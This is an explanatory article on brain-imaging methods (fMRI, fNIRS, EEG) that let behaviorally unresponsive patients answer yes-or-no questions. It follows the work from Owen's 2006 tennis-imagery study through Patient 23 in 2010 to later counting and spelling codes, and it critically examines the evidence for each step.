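# Yes-or-no communication through brain imaging with behaviorally unresponsive patients

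## Patients who may be aware but cannot answer

Yes-or-no communication through brain imaging is a way of asking questions of people who cannot speak, move or signal. The person answers by deliberately changing their brain activity, for example by imagining playing tennis for "yes" and walking through their home for "no". Researchers read the answer from a scan or from sensors on the head. The people who might need this method have either a severe brain injury or paralysis of almost every muscle, and so far only a few have answered questions this way. The method grew out of a problem in diagnosis. Doctors judge whether people are aware by watching what they do, but some people who are aware can do nothing that a doctor would see.

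### The patients

Severe brain injury often begins with coma, in which the eyes stay closed and the cycle of sleeping and waking disappears. Coma rarely lasts more than two to four weeks, according to neuroscientist Adrian Owen's Scientific American article *How Doctors Peer into the Minds of Vegetative Patients*. Some survivors then recover, while others enter the vegetative state, in which they are awake but show no behavioral signs of awareness. Many clinicians, especially in Europe, call this state unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. These patients open their eyes, sleep and wake. They may also grimace, cry or make sounds, but Owen, Schiff and Laureys (2016), in *The Assessment of Conscious Awareness in the Vegetative State*, attribute such behavior mainly to circuits in the brainstem and other regions that survive the injury. One patient they describe had been vegetative for 20 years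 and occasionally uttered a single word, usually an epithet, unrelated to anything happening nearby.

Patients in the minimally conscious state show signs of awareness that come and go but that an examiner can reproduce. For example, their eyes may follow a moving mirror, or a hand may move toward a named object. Clinicians divide the state into a lower level, "minus", in which patients track or reach for things but follow no commands, and an upper level, "plus", in which they follow commands some of the time. Neither group can communicate reliably.

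The locked-in state is different because the person is awake and fully conscious but has lost speech and movement of the limbs and face. Blinking and vertical eye movement usually survive and can be enough for communication. Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking his left eye. In the completely locked-in state, no reliable voluntary movement remains. Some people reach it through amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. Their families and doctors knew them as aware and able to talk before the paralysis, so the doubt is less often about whether they are conscious than about whether they can still communicate, while both are in doubt for a patient with a brain injury.

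### Following a command and answering a question

The standard bedside examination for brain-injured patients is the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. It has 23 items in six groups, covering hearing, vision, movement, speech, communication and arousal. The hearing and communication groups matter most here because they separately test whether a patient can follow commands and answer questions.

In the command test described in *Coma Recovery Scale-Revised Administration and Scoring Guidelines* (Giacino, Bodien and Chatelle, 2020), the examiner first watches the patient for one minute and notes any spontaneous movements. The examiner then picks a command for a movement that the patient can physically make but seldom makes unprompted, such as "stick out your tongue" or "look up", and gives it four times. The patient must respond within ten seconds each time. Three clear responses out of four count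 as reproducible command following. Four out of four on each of two different commands count as consistent command following, the highest score in that group. This score still places the patient in the minimally conscious state.

To test communication, the examiner asks six questions about something happening in plain view or within earshot. For example, the examiner touches either an ear or the nose and asks, "Am I touching my ear right now?" The questions for patients who cannot see well are about clapping. These are known-answer questions, meaning someone can check the true answer without relying on the patient. The patient may nod, shake the head, raise a thumb or use any other clear signal. If the patient gives a clear signal in response to at least two of the six questions, right or wrong, the examiner records "non-functional" communication, meaning the patient is trying to answer but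 the answers are unreliable. Functional communication requires all six answers to be correct.

That threshold is strict. In each set, the right answer is "yes" three times and "no" three times, so a patient who nods at every question gets only half of them right. A patient who signaled at random on every question would get all six right about once in 64 attempts. Giving no signal on even one question rules out the functional score, just as a wrong answer does.

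Clinicians defined the minimally conscious state so that accurate answering marks its upper boundary. *A twitch of consciousness* describes minimally conscious patients as showing more than reflexes but being unable to communicate their thoughts and feelings, so someone who answers reliably no longer fits the description. The boundary also makes practical sense, because a person who can answer can report a symptom or refuse something, while other patients depend on relatives and staff to interpret what they do.

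Patients can also emerge from the minimally conscious state by correctly using two common objects, such as a comb and a cup, on four trials out of four. *New Behavioral Signs of Consciousness in Patients with Severe Brain Injuries* cites a study in which 64% of patients with long-standing injuries showed only one new sign as they emerged, either functional communication or functional object use. Emergence therefore does not guarantee that a patient can answer questions. The total score does not settle the matter either. In the cohort behind *Prediction of emergence from the minimally conscious state at 6 months*, 37 of the 118 patients who emerged scored below the full 23 points, some as low as 16.

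All of this testing relies on the patient's muscles and on careful examiners. *Comprehensive systematic review update summary* (Giacino, Katz and colleagues, 2018), a guideline review for American neurologists, cites a study of 44 patients whom clinical teams had agreed were vegetative. Researchers who re-examined them with a standardized scale found that 41% were minimally conscious. Poor vision and weak or absent movement often caused such errors. The review adds that some investigators distrust the criteria for emergence from the minimally conscious state. Repeated examinations help reduce errors. The clinicians in *Conscious While Being Considered in an Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome for 20 Years* examined their patient seven times in one week, having found in earlier work that fewer than five examinations risk a wrong diagnosis.

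### Command following without movement

Bedside examinations cannot detect awareness in a patient who cannot move at all, however often they are repeated. Covert awareness is awareness that researchers infer from brain activity in a patient whose behavior does not show it. The literature had accumulated 25 different labels when Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus on covert awareness*, polled an international panel of experts, who preferred this term. Cognitive motor dissociation is a narrower clinical term for when a patient follows commands in measured brain activity but not in behavior. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, found it in 25% of 241 patients who showed no observable response to commands.

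Owen's group at Cambridge had first tried a simpler test, playing recorded speech to vegetative patients to see whether their brains responded. In several patients, the areas that process speech responded much as they do in healthy people. The group then played the same sounds to healthy anesthesiologists sedated with propofol. Their speech areas responded just as strongly as when they were awake, so a normal response to speech could not show that a patient was aware. The group needed a test in which the patient had to do something, so it adapted the clinical test of asking patients to squeeze a hand, asking them to imagine doing something instead.

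Two of the best tasks are imagining playing tennis and imagining walking from room to room at home. Imagining vigorous arm movements, as in tennis, activates the supplementary motor area, which is near the top of the brain and helps plan movement. Imagining walking through the home activates regions used for navigation, including the parahippocampal gyrus, deep in the brain, and part of the parietal lobe. These regions are far enough from the supplementary motor area for a scanner to distinguish the two patterns.

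In 2006 Owen and his colleagues reported results from the first seemingly vegetative patient they tested with these tasks. She was a young woman with severe brain injuries from a traffic accident, and she had been entirely unresponsive for five months. In the scanner, the researchers repeatedly told her, in a set order, to imagine playing tennis or walking through her home. Each time, the expected regions stayed active for the full 30 seconds of the task. Her brain activity was statistically indistinguishable from that of 12 healthy volunteers. By the logic of the bedside scale, she had repeatedly followed commands without moving.

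She had not yet answered a question, though. The researchers decided which task she should perform and when, so they knew what response to look for. Her brain activity showed that she could follow their instructions, but it did not reveal her name or whether she was in pain. To answer a question, a patient has to choose the task, and the researchers have to work out which one the patient chose. In *Brain–Computer Interfaces for Communication in Patients with Disorders of Consciousness*, Schiff, Diringer and colleagues (2024) point out that a patient can follow commands without having a communication channel, which they say requires at least one reliably signaled bit, a choice between two possibilities. Four years after this woman's case, Martin Monti and colleagues, in *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness* (2010), reported a patient who could make that choice.

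### What the instruments measure

The 2006 study used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen. When a patch of brain becomes more active, nearby vessels deliver more oxygen-rich blood than the cells use. Blood's magnetic properties change slightly when it releases oxygen, and the scanner detects the difference. This gives a map of the whole brain, including deep structures, at a resolution of a few millimeters. Nerve cells act within a fraction of a second, but the blood signal takes several seconds to peak and several more to subside. The signals from two mental acts in quick succession overlap, so researchers ask for long, steady efforts with rest in between.

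Scanning very sick patients is also difficult. Most have to travel to the scanner by ambulance and then lie still, which some cannot do. The metal plates and pins that surgeons often use after serious injuries can rule out a scan.

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures the same blood response with light. Sources on the head shine near-infrared light through the scalp and skull, and detectors a few centimeters away record how much comes back. Blood with and without oxygen absorbs the light differently, so changes in the returning light reveal the response. The equipment is much cheaper than a scanner and works at the bedside, but the signal has the same lag of several seconds because it still comes from blood. The light reaches only the outer layers of the brain. fNIRS can detect imagined tennis, for which Scientific American reports results comparable to fMRI in healthy volunteers,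 but the parahippocampal activity of an imagined walk is too deep for it to detect.

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the electrical activity of large groups of nerve cells, rather than changes in the blood. It tracks that activity to within thousandths of a second. It also works at the bedside, and metal implants do not disturb it. But the skull blurs the electrical signal, which makes its source hard to locate, and activity from deep structures barely registers. Muscle tension and eye movements also produce electrical signals that can drown out the brain's. Researchers therefore often have to combine many repetitions to tell one mental act from another, so getting an answer can be slow even though EEG registers brain activity quickly.

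Any of the three can be part of a brain-computer interface, a system that turns measured brain activity into an output such as a tone, a letter or an answer. With yes-or-no questions, the patient can reply but cannot raise a subject, so Schiff and colleagues call such systems "one-way". They also judge blood-based signals too slow for the fast spelling systems that would let a patient compose a message.

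### From the question to the answer

From here on, "the channel" means the whole six-step path from a spoken question to a decoded yes or no.

1. **The patient hears the question.** This requires a patient who is awake enough at that moment, without heavy sedation, and a working path from the ear to the brain. Schiff and colleagues advise clinicians to establish arousal first and then to find out which sense, whether hearing, sight or touch, still works best.

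2. **The patient understands and remembers it.** Injury to the language areas can make the words meaningless. A patient who does understand must hold the question in mind along with the code, such as tennis for yes and house for no.

3. **The patient chooses an answer.** For a known-answer question, such as a father's name, this means retrieving a fact. For an uncheckable question, one whose true answer only the patient can give, it may mean judging a sensation or forming a preference.

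4. **The patient encodes the answer.** He or she starts the mental act that stands for the chosen answer and keeps it up, often for half a minute, without drifting into the other one.

5. **The instrument measures the activity.** The patient has to keep still enough, and the signal has to be strong enough to stand out from everything else the brain and body are doing.

6. **The researchers decode the signal.** They compare it with the patterns that they expect for yes and for no. The best guide to those patterns is usually a localizer scan, in which the same patient performs each task on instruction. If the signal fits neither pattern, the result is no response, which is different from a wrong answer.

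The woman scanned in 2006 had to hear, understand and remember her instructions and then carry them out, and the scanner had to register what she did. Answering a yes-or-no question also requires the patient to choose a response and the researchers to decode it. A failure to hear, understand, remember, choose or perform can produce the same blank signal, so researchers may be unable to distinguish a patient who did not hear the question from one who forgot it halfway through or one who preferred not to answer.

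## The 2010 study: yes and no as two kinds of imagined action

Owen's group never asked the woman they scanned in 2006 a question. In an extract from his memoir, published with Duncan's review *An adventure of life and science* (2017), Owen explains that their stated goal had been to detect awareness, and that even a small change of plan needed the ethics committee's approval in advance. Some other researchers did not accept that her brain activity showed awareness, and Owen told Sutton (2017), in *At the flimsy border between life and death*, that this scepticism led directly to the next study. The group turned to asking questions because a patient's answers might convince people who did not believe the scans.

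Two of the objections are relevant to how the new study worked. Psychologist Daniel Greenberg, quoted in *The Mind Reader* (Cyranoski, 2012), noticed that each instruction ended with the name of the thing to imagine. The word "tennis" might have set off tennis-related activity by itself, with no decision by the patient. Nachev and Husain raised the second objection, which Ropper discusses in *Cogito Ergo Sum by MRI*, the editorial that accompanied the 2010 study. The researchers had compared "imagine playing tennis" with "relax", when they could have compared it with "do not imagine playing tennis". Both tennis instructions contain the word "tennis", so a difference in brain activity between them could not come from the word alone.

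According to *Into the Grey Zone* (2018), a review of Owen's memoir of the same name, healthy volunteers later heard the instructions but deliberately did not follow them, and the usual brain activity did not appear. This is strong evidence against the objection that the response is automatic, although a healthy person might be able to suppress an automatic response that someone with a brain injury would not. Asking questions offered a way to avoid this problem because the researchers could stop naming the task.

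### Five patients out of 54

*Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness* reports on 54 patients at referral centers in Cambridge and in Liège, Belgium, 23 diagnosed as being in a vegetative state and 31 in a minimally conscious state. Each patient began with two localizer scans, one for each kind of imagery. The patient had to imagine standing on a tennis court and swinging an arm to hit the ball back and forth during the first scan, and walking through the rooms at home or the streets of a familiar city during the second.

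Each localizer scan lasted about five minutes, alternating 30 seconds of rest with 30 seconds of imagining five times. The repetition helps because activity that rises and falls five times in step with the instructions is unlikely to be a chance fluctuation.

Five patients produced the expected activity on request. Four were among the 23 with a vegetative diagnosis (17%), and one was among the 31 with a minimally conscious diagnosis (3%). If the task measured how aware a person is, the minimally conscious group should have had the higher rate. All the patients in that group had shown some awareness at the bedside, yet 30 of them gave no recognizable response in the scanner, so the lack of a response on a localizer scan is poor evidence that a patient is unaware.

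Five out of 54 is not an estimate of how common the ability is among all such patients because, as Ropper points out, the researchers studied a preselected group. He also notes that every patient who responded had a traumatic injury, such as a blow to the head in a crash. No patient whose brain had been deprived of oxygen responded.

The researchers then developed a way of asking questions and tried it on 16 healthy volunteers and one of the five patients, listed as Patient 23. He had been injured in a road accident at age 24, and his diagnosis had been vegetative state for five years. The team did not question the other four patients, so the study does not show whether they could have answered.

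### A cue that gives nothing away

Before each question scan, Patient 23 heard one question and was told to answer it by imagining playing tennis for "yes" or moving around his house for "no". The scan then followed the same five cycles as a localizer scan, and only the word that told him when to start was different.

| | Localizer scan | Question scan |
|---|---|---|
| What the patient hears beforehand | Which task to imagine | A question and the code |
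| Word that starts each effort | "Tennis" or "navigation" | "Answer" |
| Word that starts each rest | "Relax" | "Relax" |
| Who chooses the task | The researchers | The patient |

The word "answer" is the same whether the true answer is yes or no, so any activity it triggered automatically would be the same in every scan. The explanation of the code mentions both tasks before every question, so it cannot account for a tennis pattern after one question and a house pattern after another. Only the question differs, and a question about someone's father has nothing to do with tennis unless the listener applies the code.

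This design answers Greenberg's objection more thoroughly than another round of commands would have. A critic could still say that the patient recognized his father's name automatically. Ropper mentions earlier work in which vegetative patients' brains responded to their own names but not to other names, and he does not take such a response as proof of awareness. But it is hard to see how automatic recognition could make the patient imagine playing tennis in particular, five times over several minutes, each time he heard the word "answer", or how an unfamiliar name could make him imagine a walk, unless he understood the code and was using it.

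The neutral cue also makes the task harder because it doesn't remind the patient what to imagine, as the cues in a localizer scan do. In a question scan, he has to remember his choice through four periods of rest, so a patient who passes the localizer scans could still fail solely because of poor memory. The method is also slow, since five minutes of scanning yields, at best, a single yes or no.

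### Decoding the answer from two regions

In an ideal case, an observer could simply see which region became active, the supplementary motor area for tennis or the parahippocampal gyrus for the house. Cyranoski describes Owen at a computer screen tracing a blue line for the motor region and a red line for the parahippocampal gyrus. During a "yes", the blue line climbed in each answer period and dropped in each rest period.

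In nine of the 16 volunteers, and in Patient 23, imagining a walk also activated the supplementary motor area. This is not very surprising, since walking is a movement too. But it means that activity in this area can't simply be read as "yes", because that rule could have turned a "no" from Patient 23 into a "yes".

If researchers measured only the parahippocampal gyrus, activity there would mean "no" and its absence would have to mean "yes". A patient who had fallen asleep would then appear to answer "yes" to every question.

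The researchers therefore compared the pattern across both regions. They averaged the activity within each region, then measured how closely a question scan resembled each of the same person's localizer scans. They read a closer match to the tennis scan as "yes" and a closer match to the house scan as "no".

Some invented numbers show why this works. Suppose a patient's tennis localizer gives an activity of 1.0 in the motor region and 0.1 in the parahippocampal gyrus, while the house localizer gives 0.5 and 1.0. A question scan then gives 0.6 and 0.9. The motor region is clearly active, so the simple rule would produce a "yes". But if we plot each scan as a point, with one region on each axis, the question scan lies only 0.14 from the house localizer and 0.89 from the tennis localizer. The answer is "no". (Straight-line distance is just the easiest similarity measure to picture.)

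The same example shows why the method needs a separate category for no response. A scan with zero activity in both regions lies about 1.01 from the tennis localizer and 1.12 from the house localizer, so a program that always picked the closer match would report "yes" for a patient who had done nothing. Researchers have to check that there is enough activity to match either pattern before they ask which one fits better.

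Comparing each person's answers with their own localizer scans matters particularly after a brain injury. Damage can weaken a response or change its balance between regions, so an average from healthy volunteers might be a poor guide. However, this makes the method depend on good localizer scans. If a patient drifts off during one of them, every later answer is compared with a faulty template.

### The answers

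Each healthy volunteer answered three questions, and the researchers decoded all 48 answers correctly. The volunteers were alert and could hear, remember and concentrate normally, so their results mainly test the measurement and the decoding. The method did very well on both, but 48 correct answers don't prove that it is infallible. A method that got one question in 20 wrong would still get all 48 right about one time in 12.

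The decoded answer was correct in five of Patient 23's six question scans, and the sixth gave no usable signal. Someone guessing at random would get all five right only about 3% of the time.

The patient correctly answered "no" when asked whether his father's name was Thomas and "yes" when asked whether it was Alexander. The two questions differ only in the name, but their correct answers are opposite, so a patient who always imagined tennis, or a decoding method biased toward "yes", would have got one of them wrong. In Cyranoski's account, the patient also answered correctly that he had brothers and that he had no sisters, so the four questions Cyranoski lists had two "yes" answers and two "no" answers.

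The patient also has to do something to answer "no" in this code. When he denied that his father was called Thomas, his brain produced the activity of an imagined walk, rather than just lacking the activity of imagined tennis. An examiner at the bedside who asks a patient to blink for "yes" and do nothing for "no" cannot tell a "no" from a lapse of attention, but the two looked different in the scanner.

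The researchers chose questions whose answers the people analyzing the scans could not know. This precaution matters because analysis involves judgment, especially about whether a weak signal is strong enough to count. An analyst who knew the father's name might unintentionally accept a faint response that indicated the correct answer and dismiss as noise one that indicated the wrong answer. Here the analysts had to interpret each scan before learning the correct answer, so they also could not have set the sixth scan aside for showing a wrong one.

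In an interview with the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Owen argued that decoding the patient's answers, which the team did not know in advance, "could only be explained by the fact that he was conscious". This argument conflates two safeguards. Keeping the analysts ignorant of the answers guards against their own bias, but it would not by itself exclude an automatic response in the patient. The neutral cue and the arbitrary code rule that out. Together, the safeguards make a strong case that the man understood the questions and meant to answer them.

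What else the patient's answers imply about him is less certain. Parashkev Nachev, who had also objected to the 2006 experiment, told Cyranoski that Owen's work treats consciousness as all or nothing, whereas some people respond in limited ways during an epileptic seizure without being conscious. Owen agreed that consciousness comes in degrees but replied that the task requires long-term memory to know what tennis is, short-term memory to remember the question, and an intention to reply. The seizure comparison seems weak because the patient gave five correct answers in an arbitrary code, and each took minutes of controlled effort.

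Ropper also warned, more broadly, that activity in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is not evidence of memory, self-awareness, despair or a continuing stream of thought. This warning is fair for the four patients who only followed commands, but Patient 23 plainly had some memory, since he knew his father's name and kept the code in mind. Still, Ropper was right that the patient's answers didn't show whether he understood his own situation. Knowing his father's name also doesn't show that he could weigh a medical decision.

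### The question without an answer

On the last question, neither region showed enough activity to analyze. The researchers could not tell whether the patient had fallen asleep, had not heard the question, had temporarily lost awareness or had chosen not to reply. Two localizer scans and six question scans add up to about 40 minutes, half of it spent on deliberate mental effort, so exhaustion could explain the lack of an answer. A patient's attention can also fluctuate for reasons unrelated to the session's length.

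Further scans could have narrowed the possibilities. If the patient had still been able to imagine tennis on instruction just afterward, sleep would have been a less likely explanation. If he had answered other questions but given no response each time the team asked this one, refusal would have been more plausible. But the team assessed him only once, for what Cyranoski describes as logistic and financial reasons.

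It is unclear what the last question was. Monti and colleagues described all six questions as autobiographical, but in *Hello, is there anybody in there?*, a review of Owen's memoir for The Times, Rumbelow (2017) wrote that the team ended this first conversation by asking, "Do you want to die?", and that this was the only question on which the patient's answer was unclear. When Sutton interviewed Owen, he also mentioned the question, saying that it was put to a patient called John and that the results were inconclusive. Owen did not correct him. John appears to be Patient 23, since the memoir, as summarized in *Into the Grey Zone*, describes him answering five questions correctly in a single session in the Liège scanner, five years after his accident.

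The accounts are hard to reconcile. "Do you want to die?" is not an autobiographical question in any usual sense, and Cyranoski reported in 2012 that Owen had so far avoided asking patients whether they wished to end their lives. Perhaps the team asked it in an additional scan that the paper left out, but then there would have been two unclear results, and Rumbelow mentions only one. If it was the sixth question, the patient's record becomes five answers to five known-answer questions, followed by no response to one question whose answer could not be checked.

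According to Rumbelow, Owen wonders whether the patient was trying to say "it depends", which the code had no signal for. A man who could not decide might have switched between tennis and the house, but this should have left some activity in both regions, and the researchers found too little in either. He might also have decided that neither answer was right and imagined nothing, which would look exactly like sleep on the scan. The scan provides no reason to prefer a more meaningful explanation to sleep, though a reader who knows the question will be tempted to supply one.

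### The change of diagnosis

Patient 23 came to the scanner with a diagnosis of vegetative state. When clinicians examined him again more thoroughly, they saw inconsistent but reproducible responses, which meant he was in a minimally conscious state. News coverage often presented him as a man in a vegetative state who had answered questions.

Further bedside testing showed some sign of awareness in three of the five patients who had responded in the scanner, including the one already diagnosed as minimally conscious. Clinicians still found no voluntary behavior in the other two. These two are the study's clear cases of cognitive motor dissociation, although neither answered a question.

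A sufficiently careful examination might have detected Patient 23's awareness without a scanner. Ropper similarly urges clinicians to diagnose the vegetative state only after detailed and repeated examinations. But the examiners may have looked harder because they knew about the scans. The researchers could not say how long the patient had been aware. He may have been conscious but unable to show it when doctors examined him in earlier years, or he may have recovered some abilities since then.

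Even after the better examination showed behavioral signs of awareness, the clinicians could not establish any form of communication with the man at the bedside. Steven Laureys, who led the Liège team, told Medical News Today that the scans had been the only viable way to communicate with him since his accident.

The bedside standard for functional communication is six correct answers out of six, so five correct answers and one silence would not have met it. This strictness has a purpose, though it seems harsh for someone who made no errors. A person who depends on the channel needs it to work on the question that matters, and nobody can know in advance which question will go unanswered.

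### What the researchers wanted to ask next

Monti suggested asking such patients whether they were in pain, so that doctors could decide which painkillers to give. According to Medical News Today, Laureys hoped the technique would eventually let some patients express thoughts and feelings and control their surroundings. Ropper thought the first and most obvious use could be to ask patients whether they wanted their medical care to continue, though he doubted that the scans could show a person to be competent.

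These proposals went well beyond what the team had tested, which was whether the patient could answer questions with known answers about his father's name. No one can check a patient's answers about pain or the wish to live. Even so, Cyranoski reports that by 2012 Owen was already asking patients whether they felt pain. Owen said it was too early to ask about ending life support, because the researchers first had to be sure they knew what to do with the answer.

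## Other ways to give an answer inside the scanner

Patient 23 had to learn an arbitrary code on the day of the scan, because imagining tennis has no natural connection to "yes", and remember it along with the question. Some healthy people produce only weak brain activity when they imagine tennis or a walk, even when they are alert and following instructions. A patient with equally weak imagery would fail the localizer scan, and the researchers would probably never ask them a question.

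Owen's group, by then at Western University in Canada, looked for a code that patients would not have to learn. Five minutes of scanning also gave only a single yes or no, a problem that Bettina Sorger and her colleagues at Maastricht University in the Netherlands were already working on.

### Counting the word that is the answer

The Canadian method relies on selective attention, the ability to listen for one thing and ignore the rest. After the question, a voice repeats "yes" among spoken digits for a while, then does the same with "no". To answer "yes", the patient counts each "yes" and ignores the stretches with "no". To answer "no", the patient does the reverse. Because the counted word is the answer, the patient doesn't have to translate the answer into something else.

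Counting takes effort, and keeping a running total while hearing the digits probably adds to it. This effort raises activity in a network of brain regions involved in attention. Researchers compare activity in these regions while "yes" and "no" are playing, and the word with the stronger response is the decoded answer. A patient who has fallen asleep should show little difference between the two, so a "no" does not look like a failure to answer.

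Here the patient repeatedly hears "yes" and "no", and a damaged brain might automatically respond more strongly to one of these words. The 2010 study used the neutral cue "answer" so that no word could trigger the response by itself. Because the patient here hears both words with every question, an automatic preference for "yes" would produce a "yes" every time. As in the 2010 study, mixing questions whose true answers are "yes" and "no" would expose this preference.

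Naci and colleagues (2013), in *The Brain's Silent Messenger*, tried the method on 15 healthy volunteers, asking questions such as whether they had brothers or sisters. They decoded 90% of the answers correctly, and most volunteers could convey an answer in less than three minutes of scanning. The imagery study scored higher, at 48 out of 48, but when Naci's group formally compared the two methods, counting worked in more people and needed less scanning.

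An error rate of one in ten among alert volunteers is still high for an important question. Shorter scans help because they leave time to repeat the question. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right about 97% of the time, and the three scans take roughly nine minutes. But a tired or confused patient's errors may well not be independent.

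Memory loss could also make the counting method fail, because the patient has to remember the question long enough to choose an answer and then remember which word to count.

### Three patients

Later that year Naci and Owen, in *Making Every Word Count for Nonresponsive Patients*, reported on three patients with severe brain injuries. Scans showed that all three could follow the command to count a word. The researchers asked two of them four questions each.

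One of the two had been diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. According to Western University, he had been unresponsive for 12 years. He answered four questions about his name and where he was, such as "Are you in a hospital?", all correctly. His answers came from two visits five months apart, which makes them more convincing than if they had all come from one session, as Patient 23's did.

A person who understood the method but chose a word at random would get all four answers right one time in 16, so the score alone is not overwhelming evidence. But most people worry that the patient isn't aware of anything, and an unaware patient wouldn't be counting words at all, so their scans should mostly show no response. Four clear responses, all indicating the right word, are much harder to explain if the patient is unaware.

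A correct answer to the question about the hospital suggests that this man had some grasp of his present situation, because he could not have learned before his injury that he would be in a hospital on the day of the scan. Patient 23's questions did not test this, since he had known answers such as his father's name long before his accident. The four answers this man gave about his own name and whereabouts show that he could understand a question, recall or work out a simple fact and direct his attention for a few minutes. They don't establish that he was able to "lead a rich mental life", as Western University claimed.

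The other patient who answered questions was in a minimally conscious state, and the evidence is weaker. Naci and Owen had planned in advance how they would analyze the scans, but that analysis produced an answer for only two of the four question scans. They then searched the whole brain for activity that distinguished the two words, and used it to infer the missing answers.

Searching more widely was reasonable because brain injury can shift activity away from the regions where researchers expect it, and a planned analysis of only those regions could miss a real answer. But a wider search is also more likely to find a false signal by chance. If noise alone has a 5% chance of producing an apparent signal in any one region, the chance of at least one false signal across ten independent regions is about 40%. Statistical corrections can account for the number of places searched, but not for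 the decision to try another analysis because the first one failed. If the first analysis had given an answer in all four scans, nobody would have needed a second one, which might have disagreed with the first.

In the planned analysis, this patient answered two questions and gave no response to the other two. Someone guessing at random would get two out of two right a quarter of the time. The later analysis is a reason to scan the patient again with the new regions fixed in advance, and it would count for much more if the answers were the same. Until then, it seems wrong to give this patient's four answers the same weight as the other man's.

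### More options from the same few tasks

A patient using a yes-or-no code cannot answer "neither" or "it depends". Assigning a different mental task to each possible answer allows more choices. *Another kind of ‘BOLD Response’* (Sorger, Dahmen and colleagues, 2009) describes an early experiment from 2004 in which volunteers steered through a simple maze using four tasks, one for each direction. Imagining a right-hand movement meant "right", for example, and mental arithmetic meant "up". Each move took two minutes and 15 seconds because the researchers had to average three attempts. The number of tasks an ordinary scanner can tell apart is also limited. *When the Brain Takes ‘BOLD’ Steps* lists only four that have worked well: imagined movement, imagined navigation, mental arithmetic and silent speech.

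Sorger's group got around this limit by using the timing of the task. The blood signal lags behind the task at both the start and the end, so researchers can still tell from the scan when someone began and how long they continued, as well as which task they did. The same task can therefore stand for different answers when it is performed at different times.

The group tested a code with four options on eight healthy volunteers. In a localizer scan, each volunteer performed three tasks (imagined movement, mental arithmetic and silent speech) for 5, 10 or 15 seconds at a time. For each person, the researchers kept the two tasks that gave the clearest signals and chose one tiny brain region to monitor for each task. The volunteer then saw a question with four possible answers, labeled A to D. To choose A, for instance, a volunteer rested for 25 seconds, imagined a movement for 10 seconds while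 the letter was highlighted on a screen, and then rested again. Any two options differed in at least two of three things: the brain region, the starting time and the stopping time. Each answer took one minute.

A computer decoded each answer by comparing the measured signal with the curve expected for each option. It expressed each match as a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. The first volunteer's first answer scored 0.84 for A, 0.30 for C and below zero for B and D, so the computer chose A. It decoded 37 of the 39 answers correctly (95%), whereas guessing would get about ten right. The volunteers had practiced for only about ten minutes before the scan.

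In one of the two errors, the volunteer had moved her head, and a better correction for movement later recovered the right answer. In the other, the researchers suspect that the volunteer made a mistake in performing the task. The best match was very poor in both cases, at 0.18 and 0.06, but the computer still ranked the options and the top one counted as the answer. A rule that treated anything below 0.4 as no response would have removed both errors and one correct answer, leaving 36 right out of 36. Such a threshold is easy to choose after seeing the results, so it would need testing on new people. It also would not catch every doubtful case. One volunteer's signal matched the correct answer, B, at 0.82, but matched A almost as well, at 0.81.

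Most of the questions were about preferences, such as a favorite color or drink, and the researchers did not know the answers. After the scan, the volunteers filled in a questionnaire to confirm what they had meant. This check works for people who can fill in a questionnaire, but researchers could not check an unresponsive patient's answers to the same questions.

### Spelling

In 2012 Sorger's group extended the code to the whole alphabet. Scientific American's *New Brain-Machine Spelling Device Could Help the Paralyzed Communicate* describes how six healthy adults chose from a grid of 27 squares, one for each letter and one for a space. Each of the three rows had its own task: mentally tracing a shape, reciting multiplication tables or silently reciting a poem or prayer. The nine squares in a row differed only in when the person started the task and how long they continued it. The examples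 in that article and in Smithsonian Magazine's *New Mind-Reading Device Lets Paralyzed People Type* fit the following layout for the multiplication row.

| Wait before starting | Recite for 10 seconds | Recite for 20 seconds | Recite for 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | I | J | K |
| 10 seconds | L | M | N |
| 20 seconds | O | P | Q |

The volunteers didn't have to memorize the method, because the screen highlighted each letter at the right time. Most of them learned it in a single one-hour session. Choosing a letter took about 50 seconds, so a ten-letter word would take more than eight minutes. The computer identified 82% of the letters correctly.

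The mistakes often came from timing. When a volunteer spelled "temples", the computer read "tekples", because M and K use the same task and end at the same moment, but K starts ten seconds earlier. Readers could still work out the word, and could also recognize "Indonesia" in "indcnerca". A wrong letter usually looks wrong in its word, so it is easier to notice than a mistaken "yes", which looks the same as a correct one. But a reader who corrects a word is guessing what the speller meant, and a patient might be unable to confirm or reject the guess as the volunteers could.

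A later test used a 9.4-tesla scanner, about three times as strong as the most powerful scanners in ordinary clinical use. According to *Magnetic resonance imaging at 9.4 T*, each participant spelled a six-letter word in 11 minutes, and the researchers decoded every word correctly. A word scored 6 if the computer's first choice was right for every letter and 12 if its second choice was always right. The average was 10.4, so the first choice must often have been wrong. The words seem to have come out right only because a person or a rule also considered lower-ranked letters. This would be an unreliable way to read a message whose content nobody knew, although the Maastricht team calls the result excellent.

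### Why these codes have not reached unresponsive patients

Sorger's group tested the four-option code and the speller on healthy people, and in 2009 said the next step was trials with locked-in patients. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published case of an unresponsive patient answering with either code.

The volunteers watched a screen to know when to start and stop, which is a likely obstacle for patients, because many people with severe brain injuries cannot see well or keep their eyes on a target. Nagels-Coune, Riecke and colleagues (2021), in *See, Hear, or Feel*, later tried sounds and touches in place of the screen, using light sensors instead of a scanner. Timing is a harder problem. If a patient using a yes-or-no code starts ten seconds late, the answer is usually still readable, because the patient imagines tennis for most of the allotted time, but in the speller the same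 delay produces a different letter. Codes like the speller's convey more information per minute but require more precise control, which is what a patient with a brain injury is least likely to have. They seem better suited to people who are paralyzed but mentally intact.

Even for those people, a scanner is an awkward place to hold a conversation. Sorger and Goebel (2020) acknowledge in *Real-time fMRI for brain-computer interfacing* that the machines are expensive, noisy and not portable. They may still help someone whose skull is too badly damaged for EEG, an example Sorger has raised, according to Scientific American.

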